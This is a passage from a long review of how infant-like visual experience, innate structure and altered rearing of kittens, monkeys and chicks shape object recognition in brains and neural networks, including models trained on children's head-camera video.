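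A high shape score doesn't guarantee good shape recognition. Lu and colleagues tested networks on pictures in which the parts of a scene, such as a forest or a market, form the outline of a cat or a teapot. Their shape-favouring network, trained on the age-based schedule, found the hidden shape in 36% of pictures, compared with 9% for an ordinary network. A network trained on pictures with altered textures found it in only 14%, although such networks are among the most shape-biased on the standard test. The age-based schedule therefore seems to improve how a network combines the parts of a shape.

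Cai and colleagues got mixed results on shape. Compared with standard training, the ordered warm-up raised one model's shape score from 41% to 45% but lowered its accuracy on black silhouettes from 54% to 41%. Both tests used only three kinds of object.

In *Learning from Natural Images Untangles Number Sense*, Cho, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested Lu and colleagues' schedule on number and proportion rather than shape. They showed networks black and white dots and measured whether the total number of dots and the proportion of white ones varied along separate directions in the representation. This separation matters when the two cues conflict, as when one picture has more white dots than another but a lower proportion of them. Young children do poorly on such problems and improve with age.

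Networks trained on the schedule separated number and proportion better than untrained networks did, but so did networks trained normally on photographs, with or without labels. Networks trained with self-supervision on computer-generated patterns separated the two better than networks trained the same way on photographs. Networks can therefore develop this ability without infant-like vision.

None of these experiments compared a network's groupings with people's. Sheybani and colleagues say that they did not aim to match human behaviour or brain activity. The most useful next test would be to give the odd-one-out task to three of Lu and colleagues' networks, one trained with the chronological schedule, one with the shuffled schedule and one with ordinary images, without first fitting any of them to human answers.

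## Deciding what to build in before learning starts

Blurring the first images a network is trained on brings its experience closer to an infant's, but an infant also starts with a brain shaped by evolution. Researchers must therefore decide how much structure to build into a model before training.

"Innate" can refer to machinery or content. Innate machinery is equipment for learning, such as a network's wiring, the loss it minimises and the rule that pairs its views. Innate content is knowledge about the world, such as a concept of an object or a template for a face. The disagreement is mostly about content, since nearly everyone accepts innate machinery. Even the classical empiricists, who traced human knowledge to experience, assumed innate senses and an innate ability to form associations.

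Built-in machinery and built-in knowledge can be hard to tell apart. One example is the rule that whatever stays in a toddler's hands is a single object. It is machinery because it pairs different views of the object for a learner, but it is also knowledge because it would be false in a world where cups often turned into spoons.

### The case for innate content

The best-known argument for innate content comes from the psychologist Elizabeth Spelke. Her *Précis of What Babies Know* (2023) describes six systems of "core knowledge" that appear early in life, work unconsciously and each deal with one subject. An earlier version of the theory had four systems, which covered objects and how they move each other, agents and their goals, numbers, and places.

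The evidence comes from infants, children and adults in different cultures, and other animals. An ability that a human infant shares with a monkey can't come from language or schooling. It could still come from experience, because infants and monkeys both see solid objects fall and block each other.

*Primary Cognitive Categories Are Determined by Their Invariances* lists four principles that Spelke and colleagues proposed for objects. Objects move along continuous paths, don't pass through each other, fall if nothing supports them, and don't change their motion abruptly. None of these principles concerns shape, which children rely on heavily when they group objects. So even if all four were innate, a toddler could use them to work out that a cup carried behind a teapot is still the same cup, but not that two different cups belong together.

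The first principle could still help her learn categories. If she assumes that objects move along continuous paths, she can treat successive views of a moving cup as positive pairs. The view scheme would then come from innate content, and she would learn the concept of a cup from the views.

Core principles may also be easier to override than the word "core" suggests. Liu and Xu (2025) report in *Children and adults can suspend core principles about objects and agents* that a small amount of counterevidence on a screen is enough to make people suspend them. People may just accept that a screen has its own rules, but the result fits the idea that an innate principle is a starting guess.

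Faces are another candidate for innate content. According to *Free viewing biases for complex scenes in preschoolers and adults*, even very young infants prefer dots arranged like a face to the same dots upside down. Some researchers have reported similar responses in foetuses, but others have questioned their methods. This preference is much less than a concept of a face. It might mainly direct infants' gaze to faces, which would give them more views of faces to learn from.

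### Brain scans of infants and of people born blind

Deen, Richardson and colleagues (2017), in *Organization of high-level visual cortex in human infants*, found that infants aged four to six months have brain regions that respond preferentially to faces or scenes, and that these regions are arranged much as they are in adults. O'Doherty, Dineen and colleagues (2026), in *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex at 2 months*, looked for a wider range of categories at a younger age. They scanned 130 awake infants at about two months and 65 at about nine months, and got usable data from 101 of the younger group and 44 of the older group.

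The infants saw three pictures from each of 12 categories, including cats, trees, towels and shopping carts. The researchers used RSA to find which pictures produced similar patterns of brain activity. In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, pictures from the same category already produced similar patterns at two months of age. This was still true after the researchers accounted for the objects' size, colour, elongation and compactness.

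The brain patterns also separated animate from inanimate things. Their correlation with a perfect split between the two was 0.20 at two months, 0.55 at nine months and 0.66 in adults. In tests of where infants look, this kind of distinction doesn't appear until about ten months.

There are several reasons for caution. The signals from individual infants were weak, so the results describe group averages. The researchers had picked the pictures partly because they produced strong and distinct responses in adults. Other visual features, such as texture, might also explain some of the similarity within categories.

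Two months is also a fair amount of experience. The younger infants were 2.4 months old on average, so if they were awake for eight hours a day, they had been looking at the world for nearly 600 hours. Most had probably never seen a crab, one of the categories, but looking at other things could have taught them features that also distinguish crabs from towels.

O'Doherty and colleagues also compared the infants' brain patterns with artificial networks. At every age, a network trained on photographs matched the patterns better than an untrained one, and a network trained without labels gave similar results. This shows that a learner could get such features from images, but evolution could also have produced them. The researchers leave open whether the features come from learning or evolution, but they doubt that experience explains everything, since two-month-olds have poor acuity and colour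 vision.

The lateral occipitotemporal cortex, which helps adults perceive shape, developed much later. It showed no sign of categories at either two or nine months, although the scans there were of similar quality. In The Transmitter's *Infant visual system categorizes common objects by 2 months of age*, Rhodri Cusack, one of the researchers, suggests that this region may depend on motor skills babies develop as they reach for and grab things. If so, handling objects might be especially important for learning about shape.

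People born blind provide a stricter test because they have had no visual experience. In 2020, N. Apurva Ratan Murty and colleagues scanned people born blind while they felt 3D-printed faces and other objects. Part of the fusiform gyrus, where sighted people's brains respond to seeing faces, responded more to the printed faces than to the other objects. So a face region can develop in the usual place in someone who has never seen a face.

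This is good evidence for innate wiring but weaker evidence for innate content. The participants had felt faces before, and their brains may have sent what they learned by touch to a region already connected to the right places. O'Doherty and colleagues also describe these regions as highly plastic in people born blind. Experiments on animals raised without faces can better separate these possibilities. Even if some knowledge of faces is innate, knowledge of other objects, such as cups, may not be.

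### The case for learning

The simplest argument against innate content is that a learner can form categories without it. Orhan and Lake's models, for example, formed clusters such as dogs and vehicles from one child's video, although nobody had built in either concept.

Aw, Kotar and colleagues provide more evidence in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, for which they trained two general-purpose models on the 868 hours of BabyView. One was DINOv3, a successor to DINOv2. To test whether it had learned where objects begin and end, they picked a patch on an object and selected the connected patches with similar representations. They scored the selection by dividing the area it shared with the object's true outline by the total area the two covered. DINOv3 scored 48.4% both after training on children's video and after its standard training on a far larger collection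 of images.

The other was V-JEPA 2, which predicts the representations of hidden parts of a video. After it was trained on BabyView, its accuracy on ImageNet was 53%, close to that of the earlier head-camera models.

These models have a lot of innate structure, but none of it is specific to concepts such as dogs or cups. Their main weakness is that they still learn less from this video than children seem to learn from their own experience. A nativist can attribute the gap to missing innate content, while an empiricist can blame the learning method, the camera or the lack of touch and sound.

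### A simple bias towards things that move other things

A third possibility is that a very simple innate bias starts a chain of learning. Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, tested this on recognising hands and telling where someone is looking, two abilities that infants develop early. Hands are hard to learn from images alone because they constantly change shape and don't stand out.

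Their program started with a detector for "mover events", in which a moving part of the image touches a still part and makes it move or change. A hand picking up a cup is a mover event. The detector compares motion in small squares of the image and doesn't need to know what a hand or a cup is. The program then learned about hands as follows:

1. It collected the image around each mover event and trained a classifier to recognise similar images.
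2. It followed each hand it found for up to two seconds, which added new poses.
3. It learned where hands usually are in relation to the face and arms, and used this to find hands that it couldn't yet recognise by appearance.
4. It retrained on the new examples and repeated the process.

The program learned from about 65 minutes of video of people moving around and handling things. About 65% of the images from mover events contained hands, while three other ways of choosing images, including one that looked for eye-catching regions, found hands less than 2% of the time. The first classifier was right about 97% of the images it labelled as hands, but found only 2% of all hands. After three rounds of retraining, the program did almost as well as one trained on hands that people had labelled.

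The same events helped the program learn about gaze, since people usually look at a thing as they reach for it. At each mover event, the program cut out the person's face and recorded the direction from the face to the event. To estimate where a new face was looking, it found the ten most similar faces in its memory and averaged their directions, giving more weight to closer matches. On people it had never seen, it was nearly as accurate as two human observers.

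Ullman and colleagues conclude that a complex concept may be "neither learned on its own nor innate". Their program is a convincing example, but besides the mover detector, they gave it a ready-made face detector and built in a link between hands and faces. They leave open whether infants are born sensitive to mover events or learn to notice them.

Gaze following may need even less innate structure than this. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* reports that infants' accuracy differs between horizontal and vertical directions. An earlier robot model had predicted this difference, but theories in which infants first understand that another person is attending to something do not predict it. The paper concludes that low-level learning may be enough if the input is well structured.

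A bias towards mover events needs footage of people handling objects in front of the camera. It would probably work less well on footage from a head camera, because every turn of the head makes the whole image move.

### The Zero-shot World Model

Aw and colleagues designed the Zero-shot World Model to learn about motion, depth and objects from children's video. "Zero-shot" means that it performs a task without training examples for that task. The model combines a learned predictor with readouts, which are fixed procedures for getting answers out of the predictor.

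#### Learning to predict a frame

Training uses pairs of frames between 0.15 and 0.45 seconds apart. The software divides each frame into 1,024 small patches. The network sees all of the first frame and a random tenth of the second, and has to predict the rest of the second. Training minimises the average squared error

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\lVert f_2 - \Psi(f_1, m)\rVert^2\big]$$

where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the frames, $m$ is the set of visible patches from the second frame, and $\Psi$ is the network.

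Suppose a toddler moves a cup to the left. The first frame shows what the cup looks like, so the network needs the visible patches of the second frame only to work out how the cup and the camera have moved. Very few patches are enough. In a test on web video, showing the network 1% of the second frame cut its error by 65%, and showing it 10% cut the error by 90%.

Unlike training on positive pairs, this method doesn't pull the two frames' representations together. A model that discarded the cup's angle would draw the cup badly in the second frame, so the method avoids the excessive invariance that view matching might produce. It also uses no recolouring or flipping.

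#### Reading out motion, depth and objects

After training, the researchers get answers from the network by changing its input slightly and comparing its predictions with and without the change.

- **Motion:** To find where a point on the cup went, they paint a small white dot on it in the first frame. They run the network once with the dot and once without it. The place where the two predictions differ most is where the point has moved to.
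- **Depth:** They replace the two frames with pictures taken at the same moment by a left and a right camera, like a pair of eyes. They then use the motion readout to find how far each point shifts between the pictures. Nearer points shift more.
- **Objects:** They take one still picture, move a patch of the cup to a new position, and let the network predict the rest of the scene. They also keep the corners of the picture fixed, to show that the camera hasn't moved. If the network has learned that the handle goes wherever the cup goes, it moves the handle too and leaves the table alone. The motion readout then finds everything that moved. They repeat this in eight directions and combine the results.

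They also tested whether the network could predict simple physical events, such as one object moving when another is pushed into it. They showed the network where a hand had moved to and checked whether its prediction was closer to the real outcome than to the starting frame.

#### Results from children's video

The table shows scores for the smaller of the network's two versions, which has 170 million parameters. The last column gives the score of the best specialised system that received the same input and learned from labels.

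| Task | Children's video, 868 hours | Varied video, about 7,000 hours | Best specialised system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following points between frames | 61.6% | 71.3% | 62.5% |
| Judging which of two points is farther away | 94.2% | 98.1% | 100% |
| Outlining objects | 49.6% | 52.2% | 62.2% |

The network was right at least 94% of the time on the physical events. V-JEPA 2 scored 96% after its standard training but only 37% after training on BabyView. None of these tests required the network to remember an object that had gone out of sight.

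Aw and colleagues also trained the network on 132 hours of video from one child, recorded when the child was 9 to 30 months old. It did about as well on most tasks as the network trained on video from all 34 children, so the variety of homes doesn't seem to matter much for these abilities. Earlier models, however, learned more about categories from varied images than from one home.

They then trained the networks on this child's video in order of age, going through it once and shuffling the clips only within periods of five minutes, thirty minutes or a day. The networks again performed about as well as before. Many networks forget old material when they learn new material, but these apparently didn't. The runs don't test whether an infant's first months are a good starting point, because the recordings begin at nine months of age.

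The network's ability to outline objects developed slowest, taking at least 70% of the training, or roughly 66 days of waking experience, to make most of its eventual gain. If a baby learned at this rate, she could learn to separate objects within her first few months. Finding that infants of that age know about objects would then be weaker evidence that the knowledge is innate. However, the network learned from sharp video of much older children, and Aw and colleagues caution that such timings depend partly on how hard each test is.

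#### Separating what the network learned from how they read it out

To find out how much the readouts contributed, the researchers tested each of two training methods with each of two readouts. In the alternative training method, the network received only a tenth of each frame. The alternative readout matched patches by the similarity of their representations, as in the DINOv3 test.

| Visible in training | Readout | Following points | Outlining objects |
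|---|---|---|---|
| All of frame 1, a tenth of frame 2 | Small changes | 61.6% | 49.6% |
| All of frame 1, a tenth of frame 2 | Matching | 52.6% | 41.7% |
| A tenth of each frame | Small changes | 54.2% | 47.9% |
| A tenth of each frame | Matching | 34.4% | 37.9% |

For following points, the training method and the readout were about equally important. For outlining objects, the better readout added 8 to 10 points and the better training method only 2 to 4. (The depth results point the same way, but the scores for the two readouts seem to come from different numbers of image pairs, so they are harder to compare.)

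DINOv3 also does well at finding objects. With the simple matching readout, it scored 48.4%, almost equal to the Zero-shot World Model's best score in this table, and it reached 51.9% on larger images. It was much worse at following points, scoring 34.9%. The Zero-shot World Model therefore has a clear advantage for motion, but not for finding objects.

#### Predicting brain activity

Aw and colleagues measured how well each model predicted brain activity in people and monkeys looking at pictures, then compared versions trained on BabyView with versions trained on standard data. In the higher visual areas, training on children's video lowered the score by 10.4% for V-JEPA 2, 2.1% for the smaller Zero-shot World Model, and 1.5% for the larger, billion-parameter version.

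These percentages make the difference look larger than it is. In the table, a score of 1 means that a model predicts the activity as well as noise in the recordings should allow.

| Model | Standard data | Children's video |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| Zero-shot World Model, smaller | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Zero-shot World Model, larger | 1.03 | 1.01 |

V-JEPA 2's score dropped more when it was trained on children's video instead of its standard data, mainly because it started higher. After training on children's video, it scored almost the same as the smaller Zero-shot World Model. The switch also reduced its training data far more, because its standard training used over a million hours of video and the Zero-shot World Model's used about 7,000. The comparison shows that the new method works well with children's video, but not how much of its smaller drop is due to the method itself.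 The scores also come from a fitted regression, which can hide differences between models.

#### Architectural nativism

Aw and colleagues call their position "architectural nativism", a term from a 1996 book by Jeffrey Elman and colleagues. On this view, a child is born with a small, fixed scaffold, made up of the network's design, its learning rule and the readouts, and learns everything else. The network's knowledge of how cups look and move, for example, comes from experience. Aw and colleagues think evolution could have supplied the readouts as brain circuits, because such short procedures take up little room in the genome. They see their results as a challenge to theories in which a lot of content is innate.

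The readouts make it hard to say that the model learned from experience alone. The object readout assumes that things moving together belong to one object, which is close to what nativists say infants know about objects. The depth readout assumes that nearer points shift more between the two eyes. The network learned which things move together, but the researchers decided to use that to find objects.

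They reply that every test supplies some kind of instruction. Someone also chose the procedure of matching patches, and a linear probe needs labelled examples, which no infant gets. This is a fair defence of their comparison with other models, but it doesn't settle where a child's readouts would come from. They acknowledge that children might learn these readouts or construct them when needed.

Aw and colleagues also say that their model doesn't address semantic categories. It can separate a cup from the table, but they haven't shown that it represents the cup as more like a teapot than a light bulb. They have released the trained networks, so a researcher could test them on the odd-one-out task without training a new model. The networks' last layers may be poorly suited to this test, because they specialise in predicting pixels and match the higher visual areas less well than the middle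 layers do.

### Building in a bias towards lasting objects

Another way to use built-in structure is to reward a model for finding things that persist. Tan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Stable Self-Supervised Object Representations in Unconstrained Egocentric Video*, do this with EgoViT, which they trained on a single 65-minute video of a walk through Zurich. Its loss has three parts:

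- **Proto-objects:** Different parts of the network each pick out a region of the image that might be an object or part of one. The model learns to represent the whole frame from these regions.
- **Depth:** The model has to estimate how far away everything is.
- **Persistence:** The model learns to represent a proto-object similarly in nearby frames, but only if a slowly changing copy of the model already represents the two views as similar.

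The condition in the third part addresses a problem that also affects gaze-centred training, where the next view may show a different object. In one comparison, adding the condition raised the share of photographs in which the model located an object correctly from 33.2% to 37.9%. But the condition may also reject the most useful pairs, such as the front and back of a cup, if the model doesn't yet represent them as similar.

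In the main test, EgoViT located objects in 45.2% of photographs, compared with 37.2% for DINO trained on the same video. In shorter training runs, adding all three of EgoViT's parts raised the score for locating objects from 27.5% to 38.3%, but raised accuracy at identifying ImageNet categories only from 21.8% to 23.2%. A bias towards objects seems to help a model locate things much more than it helps the model categorize them.

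EgoViT also relied on more than the video of one walk. The video had no depth measurements, so Tan and colleagues used estimates from Depth Anything V2, a network already trained on many other images. They found that even very blurred depth estimates helped a little, so a rough sense of depth from two eyes might be enough. The Zero-shot World Model assumes less because it uses no depth information during training, though its depth test needs two cameras.

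### Choosing what to build in for a comparison of views

A researcher comparing two sets of views can build in quite a lot, as long as both models get the same structure. The main thing to avoid is a component that brings in visual experience from elsewhere. A rule for detecting mover events takes a few lines of code, and genes could plausibly specify something like it. But a pretrained depth estimator or face detector was trained on large collections of photographs, so a model that uses one no longer learns only from a child's views.

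The built-in structure may also change how much the views matter. A bias towards lasting objects can help little with crops of a single photograph, where nothing moves, but it might help a lot with video of a toddler turning a cup. A researcher could test this by training four models, with and without the bias on each set of views. Suppose the bias raised odd-one-out accuracy by 6 points with the toddler's views and by 1 point with the crops. Comparing the views only without the bias would then understate the value of the toddler's views by 5 points, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that they don't help.

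## Testing cause and effect by changing what animals see

A researcher can train two copies of a model on different views and keep everything else the same. Nobody could ethically control what children see in this way, but researchers have done so with kittens, rats, monkeys and chicks. In these experiments, called altered rearing, they raise an animal with controlled or distorted visual input to see which abilities depend on it.

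Recordings from children can't show whether what a child sees causes what the child learns. The infants in Slone and colleagues' study who saw more varied views later learned more words, but perhaps only because they were more advanced. Researchers can rule out this kind of explanation in animals by randomly assigning what each animal sees, so that the groups start out alike on average. Training a model on a child's video is also a controlled experiment, but it shows what the model can learn from the video, which may differ from what the child learned.

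An animal that lacks an ability after altered rearing may never have learned it, or may have been born with it and lost it through disuse. Strange input can also bore or frighten an animal, or damage its eyesight in general. The most informative experiments therefore change one thing about what the animal sees, and find that it lacks one ability but has others.

### Kittens in carousels, cylinders and strobe light

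In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein published the best-known experiment of this kind. They raised ten pairs of kittens, most of them in the dark until the experiment began. Each pair spent three hours a day in a striped cylinder with a small carousel inside. One kitten walked around in a harness, and its movements pulled the other through the same turns in a gondola, so both saw nearly the same things.

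Held and Hein then tested the kittens on a visual cliff, a sheet of glass with a short drop visible under one side and a long drop under the other. The active kittens stepped onto the shallow side every time, while the passive kittens chose the deep side about half the time. After two days of moving freely in a lit room, the passive kittens passed the test too.

The passive kittens may have failed to learn because they didn't cause the changes in their view, or just because they paid less attention. In the 1980s, Richard Walk and colleagues reported that kittens that couldn't walk around, but had something interesting to watch, also learned to avoid the deep side. But in 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague had found that if a kitten used one eye while walking and the other while riding, it could later guide its movements only with the first eye. If the kitten had just been inattentive, it should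 have had trouble with both eyes.

Whichever explanation is right, the visual cliff tests whether a kitten can use vision to guide its feet, not whether it recognises objects. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a toddler has to turn a cup herself to learn what it looks like from behind. Tsutsui and colleagues' models learned to recognise toys about equally well whether the child or the parent was holding them.

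Other researchers changed the images themselves. In 1970, Colin Blakemore and Grahame Cooper kept kittens in the dark except for about five hours a day, which each kitten spent in a tall cylinder with either vertical or horizontal stripes. A wide collar hid the kitten's body from its view. At five months, the kittens seemed blind to lines of the orientation they hadn't seen. When someone shook a rod, a kitten raised with vertical stripes played with it only if it was upright. Blakemore and Cooper later recorded from more than a hundred neurons in the visual cortex of two of the cats, and found none that responded most strongly to lines within 20° of the missing orientation.

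Michael Stryker and Helen Sherk repeated the cylinder experiment in 1975 and did not find this effect. Neighbouring neurons in the visual cortex prefer similar orientations, so a few recordings can easily come from an unrepresentative patch. Stryker and Sherk therefore sampled neurons at regular intervals, and the person assessing them did not know how each cat had been raised. They did find a bias in kittens that had worn goggles with stripes inside, which keep the lines at a fixed angle to the eye even when the kitten tilts its head.

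In 1999, Frank Sengpiel and colleagues used imaging to map much larger areas of cortex. The orientation that a cat had seen took up to twice the area of the missing one, but the cat still had neurons for every orientation, including those it had hardly ever seen. Blakemore and Cooper were therefore right that early visual experience affects the visual cortex, but the effect is much weaker than they thought.

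Raising animals under strobe light comes closer to testing a view scheme, because it leaves the pictures intact and removes the continuous movement between them. In 1976, Max Cynader and Gail Chernenko reported on cats raised under a lamp that flashed about eight times a second. Neurons in the cats' visual cortex still preferred particular orientations but had lost their preference for movement in one direction over another. The loss may not be permanent, because in 1981 Tatiana Pasternak and colleagues found neurons with this preference in strobe-raised cats that had later practised judging direction in ordinary light.

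*The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* (Wood and Wood, 2024) describes a similar experiment in which researchers showed newborn rats natural films with the frames in a scrambled order. The rats developed fewer complex cells, which respond to a line of a given orientation even if it shifts slightly. This tolerance to shifts is the simplest kind of invariance in the visual system. The result suggests that brains learn it partly from the order of images, whereas a model trained on random crops learns only from single pictures.

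### Swapping objects during a saccade

If the brain treats successive views as views of the same thing, researchers should be able to mislead it by swapping one object for another between views. A saccade, or rapid eye movement, is a good time to make the swap because people see very little during it.

David Cox and colleagues tried this with people in 2005. According to *Temporal Contiguity Training Influences Behavioral and Neural Measures of Viewpoint Tolerance*, people had to move their eyes to an object that appeared to the left or right of where they were looking. In half the trials, a computer replaced the object with a different one while their eyes were moving. People did not know about the swaps, but afterwards they were more likely to confuse the two objects when comparing them across the positions where the swap had happened.

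In 2008, Nuo Li and James DiCarlo used the same technique while recording from monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, where neurons respond to whole objects. *The combination of Hebbian and predictive plasticity learns invariant object representations* explains the design. For example, a neuron might respond more to a cup than to a teapot, both above and below the centre of gaze.

1. The cup appears above the point where the monkey is looking.
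2. The monkey looks up at it, and the computer replaces the cup with the teapot during the saccade.
3. The monkey therefore sees a cup above the centre of gaze, followed immediately by a teapot at the centre.
4. When an object appears below the centre of gaze, the computer leaves it alone. This is the control.

The neuron's preference for the cup became weaker above the centre of gaze, and in some cases reversed. Responses changed only for the swapped objects at the swapped position. The monkeys did not need a reward for telling the objects apart, and nobody told them that the cup and teapot were the same. *Unsupervised changes in core object recognition behavior are predicted by neural plasticity* reports that about an hour and a half of swaps was enough to change how neurons tolerated differences in position or size, and that such changes in monkeys' neurons were large enough to account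 for changes in people's recognition.

This is the best evidence that a brain learns invariance from views that are close together in time. The monkeys' eyes, brains and past experience were the same for both positions, so only the pairing can explain the difference. The result also bears on the problem of saccades that land on a new object. Illing and colleagues' learning rule makes responses to the views before and after a saccade less alike, but the monkeys' neurons seem to have come to respond to them more alike.

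Linking views across a saccade may cause fewer problems for a brain than for the gaze-trained models, which pair the centres of successive fixations. The monkey experiment instead paired the object at the edge of vision before the saccade with the object at the centre afterwards. When a child looks from a spoon to a cup, both of these views show the cup. A researcher could build the same rule into a model by pairing the views of each saccade's target from before and after the eye movement.

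The position-specific result also fits poorly with convolutional networks as models of the brain. These networks apply the same filters everywhere in an image, so a confusion learned above the centre of gaze would probably spread to other positions.

However, these experiments changed adults' tolerance for an object's position and size, which is very different from learning that the front and back of a cup belong together. In 2001, Guy Wallis and Heinrich Bülthoff tested something closer to this by showing people heads that gradually changed into someone else's as they turned. People later tended to mistake the two faces for views of one person. False pairs of views can therefore also affect how people link different angles, but none of these experiments shows that an infant builds up invariance from nothing in this way.

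### Monkeys that grew up without seeing faces

Ordinary adult monkeys have face patches, clusters of neurons in the inferior temporal cortex that respond more to faces than to other things. In 2017, Michael Arcaro and colleagues reported on monkeys raised without ever seeing a face. According to *A Whole-Brain Topographic Ontology*, a later review by members of the same team, the monkeys' caretakers wore masks but left their hands and bodies visible, and room dividers blocked the view of other monkeys.

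After a year, brain scans found no face patches in the monkeys that had not seen faces. These monkeys did have patches for hands, bodies and scenes in the usual places, so general damage is an unlikely explanation. When they later saw faces, their responses to faces never became as strong as those of other monkeys.

In 2008, Yoichi Sugita had reached a seemingly opposite conclusion after raising infant monkeys without any view of faces for 6 to 24 months. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they looked longer at faces than at other objects, and they could tell apart similar faces of both monkeys and people. After a month of seeing faces from only one of the two species, they remained good at telling those faces apart but had difficulty with the other species.

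These results can both be correct, because looking at faces and telling them apart may not require a face patch. Evidence for this comes from normally raised monkeys. In *Development of the macaque face-patch system*, researchers repeatedly scanned four infant monkeys that lived with their mothers and saw faces all the time. Their face patches still took months to emerge. Arcaro and colleagues found that normally raised monkeys look preferentially at faces before they have these patches.

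A study of an artificial network also suggests that a learner can tell faces apart using features learned from other things. Xu, Zhang and colleagues trained AlexNet on photographs after removing every image that contained a face (*The Face Module Emerged in a Deep Convolutional Neural Network*, 2021). The network showed no significant deficit in categorising faces or telling them apart. It also developed units that preferred faces, though they were less specialised than usual. Sugita's monkeys might have relied on similar general features. The result doesn't explain why Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys had no face patches, but a few face-preferring units are not the same as a cluster large enough to appear on a brain scan.

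It is less clear which parts of the brain newborns use to detect faces. According to the review *Face detection mechanisms*, researchers have generally thought that the cortex develops too slowly to support face perception at birth. But the review also describes electrical recordings from babies one to four days old, in which the response to a face-like pattern seemed to come partly from the cortex. Such recordings show only roughly where in the brain activity occurs.

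The two monkey experiments conflict on one point. Arcaro and colleagues' monkeys did not look preferentially at faces but looked at hands instead. The difference may come from what else was in the pictures. A weak preference for faces could be visible when the alternative is a flower, but not when it is a hand, which Arcaro's monkeys knew as the source of food and play. With so few monkeys in each experiment, it is hard to be sure.

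I think a monkey needs to see faces to develop or keep a normal face patch, but can notice faces and tell them apart without that experience. So specialised brain regions may be a poor guide to which concepts an animal has.

### Chicks that saw only one object

Researchers can control everything a newly hatched chick sees, because chicks can walk and feed themselves on their first day. This is harder with kittens and monkeys, which normally need a mother, and she is a large moving object that they see. Chicks also imprint, meaning they become attached to an object they see soon after hatching and try to stay near it. Researchers can use this to test which of two objects a chick recognises without training it.

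The psychologists Samantha and Justin Wood have used this method for over a decade. *A chicken model for studying the emergence of invariant object recognition* (Wood and Wood, 2015) describes their chambers, which are plastic boxes 66 centimetres long with a screen at either end and nothing else inside that looks like an object. The food is loose grain because a heap of grain has no fixed shape. The chicks hatch in darkness, and researchers wearing night-vision goggles carry them to the boxes. Cameras then record each chick's position nine times a second, day and night, for about two weeks.

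In the basic experiment, which Justin Wood published in 2013, a chick spent its first week with one virtual object that rocked back and forth through 60°. In the second week, this object appeared on one screen and an unfamiliar one on the other. The researchers counted a trial as correct if the chick spent more time near the familiar object. The unfamiliar object always appeared at the angle from which the chick had seen the familiar one in the first week. When the familiar object appeared at a new angle, it therefore often looked less like what the chick had seen than the unfamiliar object did, and a chick that only matched images would have gone to the wrong screen.

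*Controlled-rearing studies of newborn chicks and deep neural networks* (Lee, Gujarathi and Wood, 2021) reports that chicks scored 79% when they saw the object from the familiar angle and 69% from new angles, where guessing would give 50%. Chicks can therefore recognise an object from new angles after a week of seeing only that object, through only a sixth of its full rotation.

#### Slow and smooth movement

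The Woods then changed how the object moved. When it turned too quickly, the chicks' memory of it seemed distorted in the direction of movement, and they failed to recognise it at new angles and speeds. When it did not move smoothly, they were worse at distinguishing it from other objects. Both results fit the theory that learners use slowness to learn what belongs together.

But smooth movement can't be strictly necessary. In their 2015 experiment, Wood and Wood showed ten chicks three still pictures of an object, 15° apart and changing abruptly once a second. The chicks were right on 59% of trials (standard error 3 points), which is above chance but well below the scores after smooth movement. The pictures did move between neighbouring angles in a regular order, which may have been enough.

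#### Line drawings

Wood and Wood (2024) raised chicks with animated outlines, which moved slowly and smoothly but had no colour, texture or shading inside the lines. They compared these chicks with others that had seen solid versions. The table shows how many chicks in each group recognised their objects significantly more often than chance.

| What the chicks saw | Solid version | Outlines |
|---|---|---|
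| One object turning through 60° | 11 of 11 | 4 of 12 |
| One object turning in a full circle | 10 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Four flat red shapes in a sequence | 8 of 12 | 1 of 10 |

The groups of chicks raised with outlines performed at chance in all three experiments, despite spending more than 100 hours with the drawings. The third experiment, which used flat shapes, is the most convincing because both groups became about equally attached and both versions were red. In the first two, chicks became less attached to the outlines, which could have lowered their scores.

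The title's claim that object recognition "requires" surface features is still too strong. Four chicks in the first experiment recognised their outlines, and the six chicks that saw one of the two objects scored above chance as a group. A chick that shows no preference may also be able to tell two drawings apart. The data for the solid versions came from earlier studies, so the researchers did not assign chicks to the two groups at random. The safer conclusion is that chicks learn to recognise objects much less well when they first see outlines instead of solid objects.

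People designing views can't assume that outlines contain all the information needed to learn an object's shape, even though adults recognise line drawings easily. Wood and Wood suggest that a newborn brain may need to see real surfaces first, to develop the neurons that detect edges. They also point out that the way shading moves across a turning object reveals its three-dimensional form.

#### An expectation that contrary views did not change

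Some of what chicks expect seems not to depend on what they see. In *Object permanence in newborn chicks is robust against opposing evidence* (2024), researchers raised chicks in a virtual world where objects jumped to another place while out of sight. The chicks saw this thousands of times and never saw a hidden object stay where it was, but they still searched as though hidden objects stay put.

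If the chicks had learned only from the views, they should have learned the opposite. This result also makes their success with smooth movement harder to interpret. Chicks may start out expecting objects to keep existing and move continuously, and learn poorly when the screen violates this expectation. That would be different from a general learner discovering from smooth views that objects keep existing.

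### Networks trained on the chicks' views

The chamber where a chick is raised is so simple that researchers can build a virtual copy of it in a video game. They move a camera around the copy at about the height of a chick's head and train a network on the images. They can then compare a network and an animal that learned in almost the same surroundings, which nobody can do with children.

Some of these comparisons match the networks' views to the chicks' more closely than others. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (Lee, Pak and Wood, 2021) used networks to predict which angles the chicks would find difficult, but trained the networks on both objects from all 12 sets of angles. In most other studies, each network saw one object from one set of angles, as each chick did.

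*Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?* (Pandey, Wood and Wood, 2023) tested transformers, which start with fewer assumptions about images than convolutional networks do. The transformers learned to represent frames close together in time similarly. They could then recognise the object from new angles, though convolutional networks did better.

In *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a much larger set of comparisons. Five self-supervised methods, all using the same convolutional design, scored between 68.5% and 82.6%, while the chicks averaged about 70%. But the models' scores came from a linear probe trained on labelled pictures of both objects at 11 of the 12 sets of angles. The chicks had no labels and had seen only one object from one set of angles.

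The scores of untrained networks show how much this matters.

| Network | Before training | After training on chick views |
|---|---|---|
| 34 layers, altered copies of each image | 76.1% | 80.3% |
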